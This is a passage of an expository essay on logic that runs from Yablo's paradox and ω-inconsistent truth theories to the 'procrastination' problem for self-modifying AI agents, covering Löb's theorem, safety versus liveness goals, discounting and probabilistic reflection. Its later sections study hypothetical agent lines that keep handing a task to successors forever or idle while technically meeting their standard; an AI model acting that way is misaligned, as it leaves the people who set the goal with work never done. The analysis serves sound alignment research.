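Yablo wanted a counterexample to the view that paradoxes come from circularity and that banning self-reference would therefore prevent them. In 1997 Graham Priest replied that Yablo's list is circular. Stating it in arithmetic requires a formula Y(x) that amounts to "no number greater than x satisfies this formula". Gödel's construction makes the formula refer to itself, just as it does with the liar sentence.

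Ketland (2002), in *Yablo's Paradox*, a post to a logic mailing list, puts the charge in everyday terms. Someone who says "everyone behind me is lying" does not accuse himself, but has to mention himself to say whom he is accusing. Ketland was not sure whether this counts as self-reference. J. C. Beall supported Priest in 2001 with a different argument. Nobody can write out an infinite list or point to one, so we can only pick one out by describing it, and Beall held that the available descriptions are all circular.

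In 1998 Roy Sorensen took Yablo's side with a version about an endless queue of students. Each of them thinks, "Some of the students behind me are now thinking an untruth." If one of these thoughts were untrue, every thought further back would be true, including the next student's. But the next student's thought is true only if someone further back is thinking an untruth, so none of the thoughts can be untrue. If they are all true, though, no student is thinking an untruth, which makes every thought untrue. The students all think the same words, but the words mean something different at each place in the queue.

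Sorensen conjectured that every self-referential paradox has a counterpart made of an infinite list of sentences. Roy Cook later proved theorems showing how to convert many circular arrangements of sentences into such lists. His simplest method turns the liar sentence into Yablo's list. It also turns a non-paradoxical pair of sentences, each of which denies the other, into a non-paradoxical infinite list.

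Cook discussed the charge of circularity at length in a 2014 book. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two replies to Priest. The first is that his kind of circularity occurs everywhere in arithmetic without causing paradox. For example, "17 is prime" is equivalent to "17 is prime, and the sentence '17 is prime' is identical to itself", which is partly about the original sentence. The second is to write the list in a language that allows infinitely long sentences. S1 is then "S2 is false and S3 is false and S4 is false", continued forever, S2 is the same from S3 onwards, and nothing in the list corresponds to Priest's formula.

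Priest had anticipated this kind of reply. He argued that no finite reasoner works through infinitely many premises, so we can know that every sentence in the list is refutable only through one general proof that covers them all. He located the circularity in that proof. Zhang and Halbach (2016), in *Yablo without Gödel*, then derived the paradox without Gödel's construction, using only an ordering like the one described above and axioms saying that a sentence is true if and only if what it states is the case. This weakens Priest's case, because he had presented the construction as the source of the circularity.

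### An endless hierarchy of truth predicates

Tarski's method avoids the liar paradox by dividing language into levels and putting the truth predicate for each level in the level above, so that no sentence can deny its own truth. Saul Kripke wondered in 1975 whether paradox could return if the levels had no bottom, and Albert Visser proved in 1989 that it does, using a construction similar to Yablo's list. The countdown of theories has much the same structure, since each theory trusts only the one below it.

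Visser's result uses an infinite series of truth predicates, true-0, true-1, true-2 and so on. True-n applies only to sentences whose truth predicates, if they have any, are all numbered higher than n. Each such sentence A has its own axiom, "A is true-n if and only if A".

These axioms are consistent, again by compactness. Any finite set of them has a highest-numbered predicate, true-k. The sentences that true-k has to describe are purely arithmetical, so we can interpret it as truth in arithmetic. We can then interpret true-(k-1) as truth for sentences that contain true-k, and continue in this way down to true-0.

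But no interpretation over the ordinary numbers satisfies all the axioms. Let Yn be the sentence "for every m > n, Ym is not true-n". The axioms guarantee that, over the ordinary numbers, true-n applies to a later sentence exactly when that sentence holds. Yn therefore holds exactly when no later sentence holds, which is impossible by Yablo's argument. Yablo later noted that separating the levels, as Tarski did, is not enough, because there must also be a lowest level.

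Halbach (2002), in *Yablo's Paradox*, a reply in the same mailing-list discussion, describes the liar and these endless versions as one family. Suppose each number n has a set Sn of sentences that count as true there, and Sn must contain exactly the sentences that hold over the ordinary numbers when "true" means "in Sn+1". No such sets exist. The liar paradox arises in the same way when a single set S must contain exactly the sentences that hold when "true" means "in S". Halbach adds that Löb's theorem rules out both arrangements, but that some more complicated endless arrangements are possible. The series of theories that no program can list was a similar exception.

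### McGee's theorem

In 1985 Vann McGee showed that a single truth predicate can cause the same trouble. Stern (2017), in *A Note on McGee's ω-Inconsistency Result*, states his theorem for theories that contain a small amount of arithmetic and meet four conditions for all sentences φ and ψ:

1. Whenever the theory proves φ, it also proves "φ is true".
2. It proves that φ and its negation are not both true.
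3. It proves that if φ and "φ → ψ" are true, so is ψ.
4. It proves that if all the instances φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on are true, so is the generalisation "for every n, φ(n)".

McGee proved that every such theory is ω-inconsistent. Call a sentence ω-true if it is true, and it is true that it is true, and so on for any finite number of repetitions. Gödel's coding provides a sentence M that is equivalent to "M is not ω-true". The theory can then reason as follows:

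1. Suppose M is ω-true. Then M is true.
2. M is equivalent to "M is not ω-true", so "M is not ω-true" is true as well.
3. Since M is ω-true, each of the statements "M is true", "it is true that M is true" and so on is itself true. By the fourth condition, the generalisation over all of them is true. That generalisation is "M is ω-true".
4. By steps 2 and 3, a sentence and its negation are both true, which the second condition excludes. So M is not ω-true.

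The theory proves M. By the first condition, it also proves that M is true, that it is true that M is true, and so on. It therefore proves every instance of the generalisation "M is ω-true" but also refutes the generalisation.

Stern derives the same result from Löb's theorem. With the ω-rule added, ω-truth meets the conditions that make Löb's theorem hold for provability. By the second condition, the theory proves that 0 = 1 is not ω-true, so it also proves "if 0 = 1 is ω-true, then 0 = 1". Löb's theorem then gives 0 = 1, so adding the ω-rule turns the ω-inconsistency into an ordinary contradiction.

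None of the four conditions is specific to truth. In *ω-Inconsistency without Cuts and Nonstandard Models*, Fjellstad identifies them with the standard logic of obligation, replacing "is true" with "ought to be the case".

### The Friedman–Sheard theory

The best-known theory to which McGee's theorem applies is FS, which Harvey Friedman and Michael Sheard introduced in 1987. It adds to PA axioms that make the truth of a sentence depend on its parts in the usual way. For example, a negation is true exactly when the sentence it negates is not, and a generalisation is true exactly when all its instances are. FS also has two rules, which allow inferring "φ is true" from φ and φ from "φ is true", but only when the premise is a theorem. A general axiom "φ is true if and only if φ" would bring back the liar paradox.

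FS meets all four of McGee's conditions, so it is ω-inconsistent. But it is consistent, and all its theorems about numbers are true. Barrio and Picollo (2013), in *Notes on ω-Inconsistent Theories of Truth in Second-Order Languages*, prove this for a stronger version of FS by revising an interpretation of "true" in stages:

1. Start with the ordinary numbers and let "true" apply to any set of sentences, however absurd.
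2. Replace that set with the set of sentences that hold under this interpretation. The principles about the parts of sentences now hold.
3. Repeat the replacement. Each repetition makes one more use of the two rules safe.
4. A proof in FS uses the rules only finitely often, so after enough repetitions its conclusion holds. Every stage uses the ordinary numbers, so a conclusion about numbers is true.

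No stage makes all of FS hold, because for every stage some theorem needs more repetitions. Leitgeb (2001) showed in *Theories of truth which have no standard models* that the ω-inconsistency of FS follows from Visser's theorem about endless hierarchies.

FS also proves that some theorem of FS is not true, although for each theorem separately it proves that the theorem is true. It can prove M, and it can prove that "M is true", "it is true that M is true" and so on are all theorems, because each follows from the one before by the first rule. If every theorem were true, M would be ω-true, but FS proves that M is not ω-true.

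### Whether an ω-inconsistent theory is acceptable

Leitgeb (2007), in *What Theories of Truth Should be Like (but Cannot be)*, lists eight things we would want from a theory of truth, including a standard interpretation. A theory of truth is supposed to be about sentences, which are finite strings of signs. If the theory holds only in models with extra, nonstandard numbers, we can't take it to be about finite strings alone.

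By McGee's theorem, this requirement conflicts with others on the list if we keep classical logic. FS gives up the standard interpretation. Another theory keeps it and uses classical logic throughout, but drops the rule that the truth of a sentence is determined by the truth of its parts. In that theory, "L or not L" is true when L is the liar sentence, although neither "L" nor "not L" is true. A third theory keeps both the standard interpretation and the rule, but the sentences that are true according to the theory obey a weaker logic than the theory itself. Leitgeb does not say which loss is the least serious.

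Barrio and Da Re, in *Truth without Standard Models*, argue that we should reject ω-inconsistent theories of truth. FS proves more truths about numbers than PA, including PA's consistency, but they object that FS cannot be describing the ordinary numbers, because every model of FS contains extra ones. In each model, the truth predicate also applies to something that is not a sentence, because its code is one of these extra numbers.

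Their strongest argument is that FS proves that some theorem of FS is not true. Supporters of FS who accept this admit that their theory is unsound, and those who deny it reject something the theory proves.

The problem is worse in second-order arithmetic if we interpret "every set of numbers" to mean literally every set. This rules out nonstandard models, and Barrio and Picollo show that FS then has no models, though it is still consistent.

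Other logicians are less worried. Sheard did not think ω-inconsistency seriously limits the use of such theories, and Leon Horsten points out that FS proves nothing false about numbers. Halbach and Horsten claim that the problem affects only odd self-referential sentences about truth, where our intuitions are of little use. Barrio and Da Re answer that "every theorem of FS is true" is not an odd sentence, and that anybody who adopts FS should want to assert it.

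Shunsuke Yatabe instead defends ω-inconsistent theories by connecting them with co-induction, a method of defining endless objects such as infinite streams of data. He argues that rejecting these theories means rejecting a method that computer scientists need. Barrio and Da Re reply that other theories of truth allow such definitions and still have standard models. Their reply seems right, since one such theory is enough to show that the method does not require ω-inconsistency.

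Horsten's defence is good enough for someone who uses FS only to draw conclusions about numbers. An agent that used FS to determine whether a program eventually halts would never reach a false conclusion. The guarded descending sequence has no such defence, because its false theorem, that some number codes a contradiction in ZF, is a statement about numbers.

### From "true" to "provable"

The button argument leads to false statements about numbers because it uses "provable" where Yablo uses "true", and provability is a matter of arithmetic. Let W(n) be the statement that some agent after n presses. In the Procrastination Theorem, agent m presses exactly when its theory Tm does not prove W(m). So:

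W(n) holds if and only if, for some m > n, W(m) is not provable in Tm.

This is Sorensen's queue with "provable in Tm" in place of "true". Each waiting agent has concluded that somebody further back has no proof that would justify waiting, just as each student in the queue thinks that somebody further back is thinking something untrue.

The reasoning is also the same. If the next student's thought is untrue, there is an untruth behind this student. If it is true, there is an untruth still further back. The second case uses the step from "this thought is true" to the thought itself. Agent n's matching step goes from "W(n+1) is provable in Tn+1" to W(n+1), which the soundness schema for Tn+1 permits.

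The truth principle also allows an inference from a statement to its truth. Provability has no such general principle, but the agents do not need one. Once Tn has proved W(n), the proof can be checked in PA, so PA proves that W(n) is provable in Tn, as in McGee's first condition.

Without the soundness schema, the same list is harmless. Suppose every agent uses PA. W(n) implies that some statement is unprovable in PA, and therefore that PA is consistent. If PA proved any of the statements W(n), it would also prove its own consistency, which is impossible if PA is consistent. So PA proves none of them, every agent presses, and every W(n) is true.

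Ketland's distinction between separate axioms and a general one also has a counterpart. In the guarded sequence, PA can prove of each agent separately that it waits, but not that all of them do. In the unguarded one, PA can prove that they all wait, so T0, which includes PA, proves both that nobody presses and that somebody does.

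## Goals of avoiding harm and goals of getting something done

The agents in the guarded descending sequence were wrong about what would eventually happen. But they never wrongly concluded that something would never happen, because a consistent theory that includes PA can't prove a false Π1 statement. So it is much easier to trust a successor to avoid harm than to get something done.

### Safety and liveness

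The computer scientist Leslie Lamport introduced this distinction in 1977 for programs that may run forever, and *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) made it precise. In that paper, a run of a program is an infinite sequence of states. If the program stops, the run repeats its last state forever. A property is a set of runs, and a program has the property if every run it can produce is in the set.

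A safety property is a requirement that something bad never happens. Any run that violates it does so after finitely many steps, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation. For example, if a computer must serve requests in the order they arrive, it violates this requirement as soon as it serves one out of turn.

A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as a program finishing or every request getting an answer. Any finite beginning of a run can be continued so that the whole run has the property.

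The goal in the button problem is a liveness goal. After a million steps of waiting, a press would still achieve it, so nobody can ever observe that the agents have failed. It also belongs to a narrower class that Alpern and Schneider call absolute liveness. A run that achieves such a goal still achieves it if any finite delay is added at the start, which is why waiting seems harmless. The goal of answering every request is not in this class, because a run with no requests achieves it, but the same run added after an unanswered request does not.

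"Somebody presses the button by step 100" is a safety goal, even though it sounds like a goal of getting something done. If nobody has pressed the button by step 100, the agents have failed permanently.

To prove a safety property, programmers show that the program starts in an acceptable state and that no step leads from an acceptable state to an unacceptable one. To prove a liveness property, they find a quantity that keeps falling but can't fall forever, such as the number of tasks left. The commenter on Taylor's post noticed that the agents in the button problem have no such quantity.

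Suppose each agent in an endless sequence acts and then hands over to a successor. If every agent avoids harm at its own step, no harm ever occurs, and the safety goal is met. But if every agent merely keeps a job possible and leaves it to the next, the job may never get done.

### Splitting a goal in two

Many goals combine safety and liveness, such as pressing the button without ever damaging the building. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Their proof uses topology, but the result can also be proved directly.

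Let P be the set of runs that achieve the goal. Let S be the set of runs whose every finite start can be extended to a run in P. S is a safety property, and it contains every run in P. Let L be the set of runs that are in P or outside S.

1. A run that is in both S and L must be in P, because the other runs in L are outside S. Every run in P is in both. So P is exactly the overlap of S and L.
2. Now take any finite start. If some continuation of it is in P, that continuation is also in L.
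3. If no continuation is in P, this start rules out P. Every continuation is then outside S, and so in L.
4. Every finite start therefore has a continuation in L, which makes L a liveness property.

In the example, S is the requirement that nobody ever damages the building. For runs that satisfy S, L adds only the requirement that somebody eventually presses the button.

Other splits are possible. Alpern and Schneider also show that every property is the overlap of two liveness properties if the world has at least two possible states. So even "nobody ever damages the building" is equivalent to a pair of claims about what eventually happens. A designer who wants successors to inherit as much of the goal as possible should use the split above, because S is the strongest safety property that P implies.

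### The distinction in arithmetic

Suppose the world is computable, so that a program can work out its state at any given step. The program can then check whether the world still exists at step t, or whether somebody presses the button at step t. "The world is never destroyed" is therefore a Π1 statement, and "somebody eventually presses the button" is a Σ1 statement.

"Somebody presses the button again and again forever" is more complicated. It means that for every step there is a later step with a press. Logicians call a statement of this form Π2. Observing finitely many steps can't prove or refute it, because the presses could still stop or resume later. Alpern and Schneider count such goals as liveness goals, even though the "good thing" consists of infinitely many events.

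A safety goal corresponds to a Π1 statement only if a mechanical check can recognise the harm when it happens. A goal of avoiding irreversible harm is still a safety goal when nobody can compute whether the harm has occurred, but it may not be Π1.

### A sequence that trusts only consistency

Fallenstein designed the consistency-only sequence for Π1 goals. Let ψ(n) now stand for "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in ZFC". The theory Tn consists of PA plus one axiom:

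if ψ(n), then Tn+1 is consistent.

The guard is almost the same as the one in the guarded descending sequence, but that one applied to the full soundness schema. We assume that ZFC is consistent. As before, PA can then verify each ψ(n), so each Tn proves that Tn+1 is consistent.

The consistency proof follows the one for the guarded descending sequence. If ZFC were inconsistent, the first failure of the guard would again turn the sequence into a countdown, but a simpler one that ends in PA. Each earlier theory, back to T0, would be PA plus the statement that the next theory in the sequence is consistent. ZFC can prove all of these theories consistent, and the rest of the argument is unchanged.

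Each Tn is therefore sound, because its only axiom beyond those of PA is that Tn+1 is consistent if ψ(n) holds, and Tn+1 is consistent. In the guarded descending sequence, consistency was not enough to make the extra axioms true, because they stated that everything the next theory proved was true.

Each theory in that sequence also proved that ZF is inconsistent, but the derivation fails for the consistency-only sequence. The derivation began by adding the statement C, "ZF is consistent", to every theory. Here C would be "ZFC is consistent", and each enlarged theory would have to prove that the next enlarged theory is consistent, which means proving that Tn+1 does not refute C. The consistency of Tn+1 doesn't guarantee this, because a consistent theory can refute a true Π1 statement.

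*Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (2025) reports that Gaifman asked whether a program could list an endless series of this kind. Fallenstein's sequence shows that one can, but the paper adds that all such series are highly non-uniform. Fallenstein's is non-uniform because each theory needs its own calculation to check the guard.

### Why consistency is enough for a promise to avoid harm

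Suppose Tn+1 proves a Π1 statement φ, such as "the world is never destroyed". A theory that knows only that Tn+1 is consistent can conclude that φ is true:

1. Suppose φ is false. Then some number fails the check. In the example, it is the number of a step at which the world no longer exists.
2. PA can carry out the check on that number, so PA refutes φ.
3. Tn+1 includes PA, so it refutes φ too.
4. Tn+1 then proves both φ and its negation, which makes it inconsistent.
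5. But Tn+1 is consistent, so φ is true.

Tn can carry out this reasoning for all Π1 statements, even though it doesn't know in advance which of them Tn+1 will prove.

Before a successor takes an action b, it proves "if I take b, the world is never destroyed". Whether the successor takes b can be checked mechanically, so the conditional is still Π1. The successor's parent can therefore trust the proof. The successor can trust its own successor in the same way, and this can continue forever, unlike in a countdown.

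If the goal were that nobody ever presses the button, agent 0 could refrain from pressing it and build agent 1 with a proof that nobody will press it later. Agent 1 could do the same, and so on, with each agent passing responsibility to the next just as in the button problem. Nobody would ever press the button, so every agent would have been right.

### A promise of eventual success

The proof fails if φ is a Σ1 statement, such as "somebody eventually presses the button". Suppose φ is false. Then for each step, PA proves that nobody presses the button at that step, but it may not prove that nobody ever presses it. Tn+1 can therefore prove φ without contradicting itself, so its consistency does not show that φ is true.

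In the consistency-only sequence, Tn can't make up for this by examining Tn+1 more closely. Call the one extra axiom of Tn A. It is a Π1 statement, so "not A" is a Σ1 statement. Suppose Tn could prove that every Σ1 theorem of Tn+1 is true:

1. Tn would then prove "if Tn+1 proves 'not A', then A is false".
2. But A is an axiom of Tn. So Tn would prove that Tn+1 does not prove "not A".
3. Tn+1 includes PA, so Tn would also prove that PA does not prove "not A", and hence that PA plus A is consistent.
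4. PA plus A is Tn. So Tn would prove its own consistency, which it can't do because it is consistent.

An agent in this sequence can still accept some claims about what its successor will achieve. If it has time to simulate its successor and the simulation presses the button, it can prove that the successor will press the button without having to trust it. But if it knows only that the successor will have proved that somebody eventually presses the button, it has no general principle for concluding that somebody will.

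Other endless series allow more trust. In the one built with θ, for example, each theory trusts the next about Σ1 statements. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) reports another such series. An agent in a series like this can accept a successor that promises only to press the button eventually.

The agent can also accept a promise to press again and again forever. If the next theory proves the Π2 statement "for every step there is a later press", it also proves each instance, such as "there is a press after step 50". Each instance is a Σ1 statement, so the agent can trust it, and if every instance is true, so is the Π2 statement.

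"From some step on, the button stays down forever" is a Σ2 statement. The Procrastination Theorem rules out an endless series of sound theories that a program can list and that trust one another about all Σ2 statements. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* left open whether such a series could exist if the program may revise its choice of theory for each place, as long as it eventually settles on one. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* points out that it then matters how one theory describes the next. Even if such a series exists, agents would find it hard to use, because a parent must give its successor a definite theory before knowing whether a later revision will replace that theory.

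### Promises with a deadline

If the button goal has a deadline, any of these agents can pass it on to a successor. A mechanical check can establish whether somebody presses the button by step 1,000, so a parent can trust a proof in its successor's theory that somebody will, even if it knows only that the theory is consistent.

Suppose each agent presses unless it has a proof that a later agent will press by step 1,000. If nobody has pressed before step 1,000, agent 1,000 can't have such a proof, so it presses. This rule works even in the guarded descending sequence, whose theories never prove a false statement about a finite check.

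The deadline has to be the same for every agent. If each agent had to ensure a press within 1,000 steps of its own turn, agent 1 could guarantee only a press by step 1,001. Agent 0 needs one by step 1,000, so it couldn't rely on that guarantee.

Suppose instead that the successor may choose the date, but must prove that somebody will press by that date before it leaves the job to anyone else. The parent can trust such a proof for any date, so it can conclude that somebody will press eventually. But it can't satisfy the same rule itself, because it doesn't know which date the successor will choose. Iterated provability had the same difficulty, since the parent could not say how many boxes its successor's proof would have.

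The need for a deadline is a serious limitation when only a successor can finish the task. In the ordinary button problem, an agent that can't accept its successor's promise presses the button itself. If only a more capable successor could do the job, the agent would need a time limit that it could prove the successor would meet. That may be possible for building a bridge, but there may be no known limit for proving an unsolved conjecture. An agent that trusts only consistency then has no general way to delegate the task, even if the successor would succeed.

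### A line of agents that does nothing

Trusting the successor's proofs has another limitation, even when there is a deadline. The parent can conclude that any action the successor takes will work, but not that the successor will find a proof and act.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff allowed for this by using a weaker standard, under which an agent may act if it can prove that doing so will either achieve the goal or disturb nothing. A parent agent can then build a successor that might never find anything useful to do.

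A line of agents that only builds more agents meets this standard, provided that building a successor doesn't count as disturbing anything. This may be acceptable for a goal like not destroying the world. If the goal is to press a button, the agents fail without believing anything false, because "either somebody presses the button or nothing is disturbed" is true of an endless line of idle agents.

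Inaction isn't always enough to meet a safety goal. If an asteroid will destroy the world at step 50, somebody has to deflect it before then. An agent in the consistency-only sequence may leave this to a successor only if it can prove that the world will survive. Since its theory is sound, the world will then survive, either because somebody deflects the asteroid in time or for some other reason. But the agent needs a better fallback than doing nothing in case it can't find such a proof.

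### Discounting later results

Fallenstein and Soares found a way to use Π1 trust for goals beyond preventing harm. They give each time step a weight, and the weights shrink fast enough that their sum is finite. A plan scores between 0 and 1 at each step, and its total value is the weighted sum of these scores. As before, the agent needs a proof that its plan is at least as good as its fallback.

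That comparison involves two infinite sums, but it is possible to rewrite it as a Π1 statement. Write w for the weights, a for the earnings of the plan and f for those of the fallback. The plan is at least as good exactly when, for every T and T′:

w₀a₀ + … + w_T·a_T + (all the weights after step T) ≥ w₀f₀ + … + w_T′·f_T′

The left side is the most the plan could be worth, given what it earns up to step T. The right side is the least the fallback could be worth, given what it earns up to step T′. If the plan is at least as good as the fallback, the inequality holds for every T and T′. If the plan is worse, both bounds eventually get close enough to the true values that the inequality fails for some T and T′.

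If the weights, their sum and the earnings are all computable fractions, each case is a finite calculation. Agents in the consistency-only sequence can therefore trust one another's proofs about which plans are at least as good. Fallenstein and Soares say this leads to a result like their original one for approving successors.

For example, suppose that steps 0, 1, 2, ... have weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ..., and that the agents earn one unit at the step when somebody presses the button and at every later step. Pressing at step 0 is then worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 1. Pressing at step k is worth 1/2^k, and never pressing is worth 0.

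The claim that waiting is as good as pressing now is false. An agent that waits earns nothing at step 0, and the remaining weights add up to 1/2, so it earns at most 1/2. An agent that presses now earns 3/4 in the first two steps alone. PA proves that the claim is false, so no consistent theory that includes PA proves the claim, and an agent whose fallback is to press does so at step 0.

Discounting doesn't prevent useful delegation. Suppose agent 0 has poor tools and would earn only 0.4 per step by pressing the button, but agent 1 could press it properly and earn 1 per step. Pressing now is worth 0.4, and leaving it to agent 1 is worth 1/2. If agent 1's design guarantees that it will either press or have a proof that its plan is worth at least 0.4, agent 0 can safely wait. Agent 1 can't meet that minimum by putting the job off again, because a press at step 2 or later would be worth at most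 1/4.

If the fallback is worth 0, there is no such deadline. An agent whose fallback is to do nothing may wait forever, because waiting forever is exactly as good as its fallback.

Requiring the plan to be strictly better than the fallback would remove this tie, but "strictly better" is a Σ1 statement. A finite calculation can prove it by showing that the plan's guaranteed earnings exceed the most the fallback could earn, but no finite calculation can rule out an advantage too small for it to detect. So agents that trust only consistency have no general way to accept a successor's proof that something is strictly better. They could instead require an advantage of at least some fixed amount, such as 0.01, which is again a Π1 statement.

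### The jump at infinity

Without discounting, a press after any finite delay is worth 1, and never pressing is worth 0. A run in which somebody presses after a trillion steps is identical for the first trillion steps to a run in which nobody ever presses, yet their values differ as much as possible. Because this is true however long the delay, the value is discontinuous. Satan's apple, a puzzle about accepting infinitely many slices of an apple, has the same kind of discontinuity.

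With the weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the value is continuous. Two runs that agree for the first 20 steps can differ in value by at most 1/2^20, about one in a million.

*An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* uses the button problem to show that requiring an agent's utility function to be computable rules out even some goals that are easy to describe. Suppose a program could read any run and determine whether somebody ever presses the button. Given a run in which nobody does, it would have to answer after reading only a finite part. It would then wrongly give the same answer for a run that matches that part but has a press later, so no such program can exist.

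A safety goal is also discontinuous, but it jumps in a harmless direction. Suppose a world that lasts forever is worth 1 and one that ends is worth 0. The value stays at 0 however late the end comes, and jumps to 1 only if the end never comes. Putting off the end forever is therefore better than putting it off for any finite time, whereas with the undiscounted button goal, putting off the press forever is worse than any finite delay.

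### Whether a good future is a discounted one

Discounting solves the button problem by changing what the agent wants. This may not matter much for a single press, because people who want a job done usually prefer it done sooner. Taylor explained her doubts about such goals by asking whether a wonderful human civilisation that eventually dies could last long enough to be almost as good as one that exists indefinitely.

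If a goal discounts the future, there is always a date after which all the remaining years together carry very little weight, because the weights have a finite sum. Suppose each year counts for 1 per cent less than the year before. The first thousand years then carry more than 99.99 per cent of the total weight. An agent with this goal would accept the end of civilisation after a thousand years in exchange for making each of those years 0.01 per cent better. With a lower discount rate, the agent would still accept such a trade, but only if the end came later.

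The objection is a good reason not to discount survival, and agents can trust one another about survival without discounting it. If a civilisation already exists and a mechanical check can tell whether it still does, "it never dies out" is a Π1 statement without any discounting. Agents could require proof both that a plan never ends the civilisation and that the plan's discounted value is high enough. Both requirements are Π1, so agents that trust only consistency can pass them on together indefinitely.

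The goal is harder to handle when the civilisation doesn't exist yet. "Eventually found a civilisation that then lasts forever" is a Σ2 goal, like the goal that the button eventually stays down. Setting a deadline for the founding would make the goal Π1, but it would also change the goal, because a civilisation founded a year after the deadline would count as a failure.

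## Procrastination when proofs are replaced by probabilities

The agents described so far act only on proofs, and Löb's theorem applies to proofs. An agent that acts on high probability might therefore be able to trust its successors without being blocked by the theorem, and a little uncertainty might also stop it from putting off the button press forever. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász proposed a logic for such an agent. An agent using this logic can know its own probabilities to within any margin of error, but it still never presses the button.

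### A logic that almost knows its own probabilities

The logic gives every sentence φ a probability P(φ). These probabilities must be coherent, meaning that P gives probability 1 to logical truths and 0 to contradictions, and that P(φ) equals P(φ and ψ) plus P(φ and not ψ). We can then think of P(φ) as the chance that φ holds in a model drawn at random. P also gives probability 1 to the axioms of some ordinary theory, such as PA or ZFC, and therefore to all its theorems. We say that P is certain of φ if P(φ) = 1.

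The language has a symbol for P, so sentences can mention their own probabilities. Ideally, P would be certain of the exact value of each of its probabilities, but this is impossible because of a relative of the liar sentence, the sentence G defined as "P(G) < 1".

1. Suppose P(G) is less than 1. Then P is certain that P(G) < 1. That is what G states, so P(G) is 1 after all.
2. Suppose P(G) is 1. Then P is certain that P(G) = 1. That contradicts G, so P(G) is 0.

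Christiano and his co-authors ask for slightly less. Their reflection principle requires that, for every sentence φ and all fractions a and b:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P is certain that a < P(φ) < b.

The first half of the liar argument still works, so P(G) is 1. The second half fails because P no longer has to assign probability 1 to the statement that P(G) is exactly 1. It does assign probability 1 to the statements that P(G) is above 0.99, above 0.999 and so on, and to G itself, which states that P(G) is below 1. These statements are compatible in a nonstandard model, where P(G) can fall short of 1 by an amount smaller than any ordinary positive fraction. Dividing 1 by one of the model's extra numbers gives such an amount.

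MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) called the result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem on the undefinability of truth. The paper used a fixed-point theorem to prove that a suitable P exists, but the proof gives no way to compute P. An agent that uses P is therefore even more idealised than one that searches for proofs.

### Why it looked like a way round Löb

Suppose a parent and its successor both use P, and the parent needs the probability of φ given that the successor's probability for φ is above 0.99. If P(φ) is above 0.99, P assigns this condition probability 1, so the answer is P(φ). If P(φ) is below 0.99, P assigns the condition probability 0, and the parent does not need an answer. This reasoning can fail only when P(φ) is exactly 0.99. Apart from that case, the parent can trust its successor's probabilities more fully than any consistent theory can trust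 its own proofs.

Löb's theorem also has no direct counterpart here. It implies that Henkin's sentence, which asserts its own provability, is provable. Let H be the sentence "P(H) > 1/2". The reflection principle allows P(H) to be either 1 or 0. If P(H) is 1, P assigns probability 1 to "P(H) > 1/2", which is H itself. If P(H) is 0, P assigns probability 1 to "P(H) < 1/2", which implies that H is false. *Meditations on Löb’s theorem and probabilistic logic* grew out of an attempt to prove a probabilistic version of Löb's theorem that would analyse sentences like H.

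So P can trust itself about H without believing H, but it can also believe H only because it believes H. In the button problem, a belief of this kind keeps the agents waiting.

### Waiting for a 99 per cent chance

Let W(n) be the statement that some agent after agent n presses the button. Suppose all the agents use P, and agent n presses unless P(W(n)) is at least 0.99.

Fallenstein showed that the paradox returns in this logic in a short report called *Procrastination in probabilistic logic*, which MIRI announced in 2014. Fallenstein and Soares say that it returns "in almost the same form" as for agents that use proofs. A short argument shows how this happens:

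1. Suppose P(W(n)) is below 0.99 for some n.
2. If an agent after n+1 presses, that agent also comes after n. So P(W(n+1)) is no higher than P(W(n)), and is also below 0.99.
3. By the reflection principle, P is certain that P(W(n+1)) is below 0.99. It is therefore certain that agent n+1 presses.
4. Agent n+1 comes after agent n, so P(W(n)) is 1, which contradicts line 1.
5. So P(W(n)) is at least 0.99 for every n, and every agent waits.

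The same argument works if the agents demand a probability of 0.999, or even 1.

Using probabilities didn't introduce any useful doubt. If an agent doubted that anybody would press the button later, it would know that its successor had the same doubt and would press because of it. The agent could then be certain of a later press, so it would have no reason to doubt.

Suppose P(W(n)) is above 0.99 for every n. By the reflection principle, P then assigns probability 1 to agent n waiting, for each standard number n. But P also assigns a probability above 0.99 to some agent pressing. The probabilities of pressing for the agents with standard numbers add up to 0, so a model drawn at random according to P has a chance above 0.99 of being nonstandard and containing a press at a nonstandard time. In the guarded descending sequence, the agents were certain of such a press.

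### The version with reflective oracles

Taylor gave a simpler version using reflective oracles, which are derived from the same logic. Given a program that makes random choices and a number p, a reflective oracle answers whether the program outputs 1 with probability above p. The program may consult the oracle, even about itself. The oracle must answer "yes" if the probability is above p and "no" if it is below p, but it may answer at random if the probability is exactly p.

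The oracle's random answers prevent the liar paradox. A program can query the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above 1/2, then output 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". If the probability were above 1/2, the program would always output 0, and if it were below 1/2, the program would always output 1, so it must be exactly 1/2. The oracle then gives each answer half the time.

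In Taylor's version of the button problem, each agent i has two programs. Program Ai outputs 1 if agent i presses. Program Bi is meant to output 1 if agent i or a later agent presses. Write ai and bi for their probabilities of outputting 1. The rules are:

- If bi+1 is less than 1, agent i presses, so ai is 1. If bi+1 is exactly 1, agent i may press or wait.
- Bi outputs 1 if Ai does or if Bi+1 does.

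Bi can't run the programs of all the later agents, because it would never finish if none of them pressed the button. Instead, it uses the oracle to produce a random output that is 1 with probability bi+1.

Every bi must then be 1. Suppose some bi were less than 1. By the second rule, bi+1 is no greater than bi, so it would also be less than 1. By the first rule, agent i would press, and bi would be 1, which contradicts the assumption.

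But once every bi is 1, the first rule lets every agent either press or wait. If they all wait, the second rule reduces to bi = bi+1, which holds when all of these probabilities are 1. So the oracle can answer that a press is certain even though no agent ever presses.

The oracle's answers about the programs are all correct. Bi does output 1, because it relies on the oracle's answer about Bi+1, which relies on the answer about Bi+2, and so on. The mistake is to interpret this output as meaning that somebody presses the button. The second rule was supposed to give it that meaning, but when everybody waits, the rule requires only that the probabilities be equal. The equations in the proof-based version had the same gap.

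Taylor hoped that solving this simpler problem would help with the probabilistic logic. Fallenstein suggested requiring that sufficiently late actions have little effect on the outcome, as they do under discounting.

### A true principle that P must disbelieve

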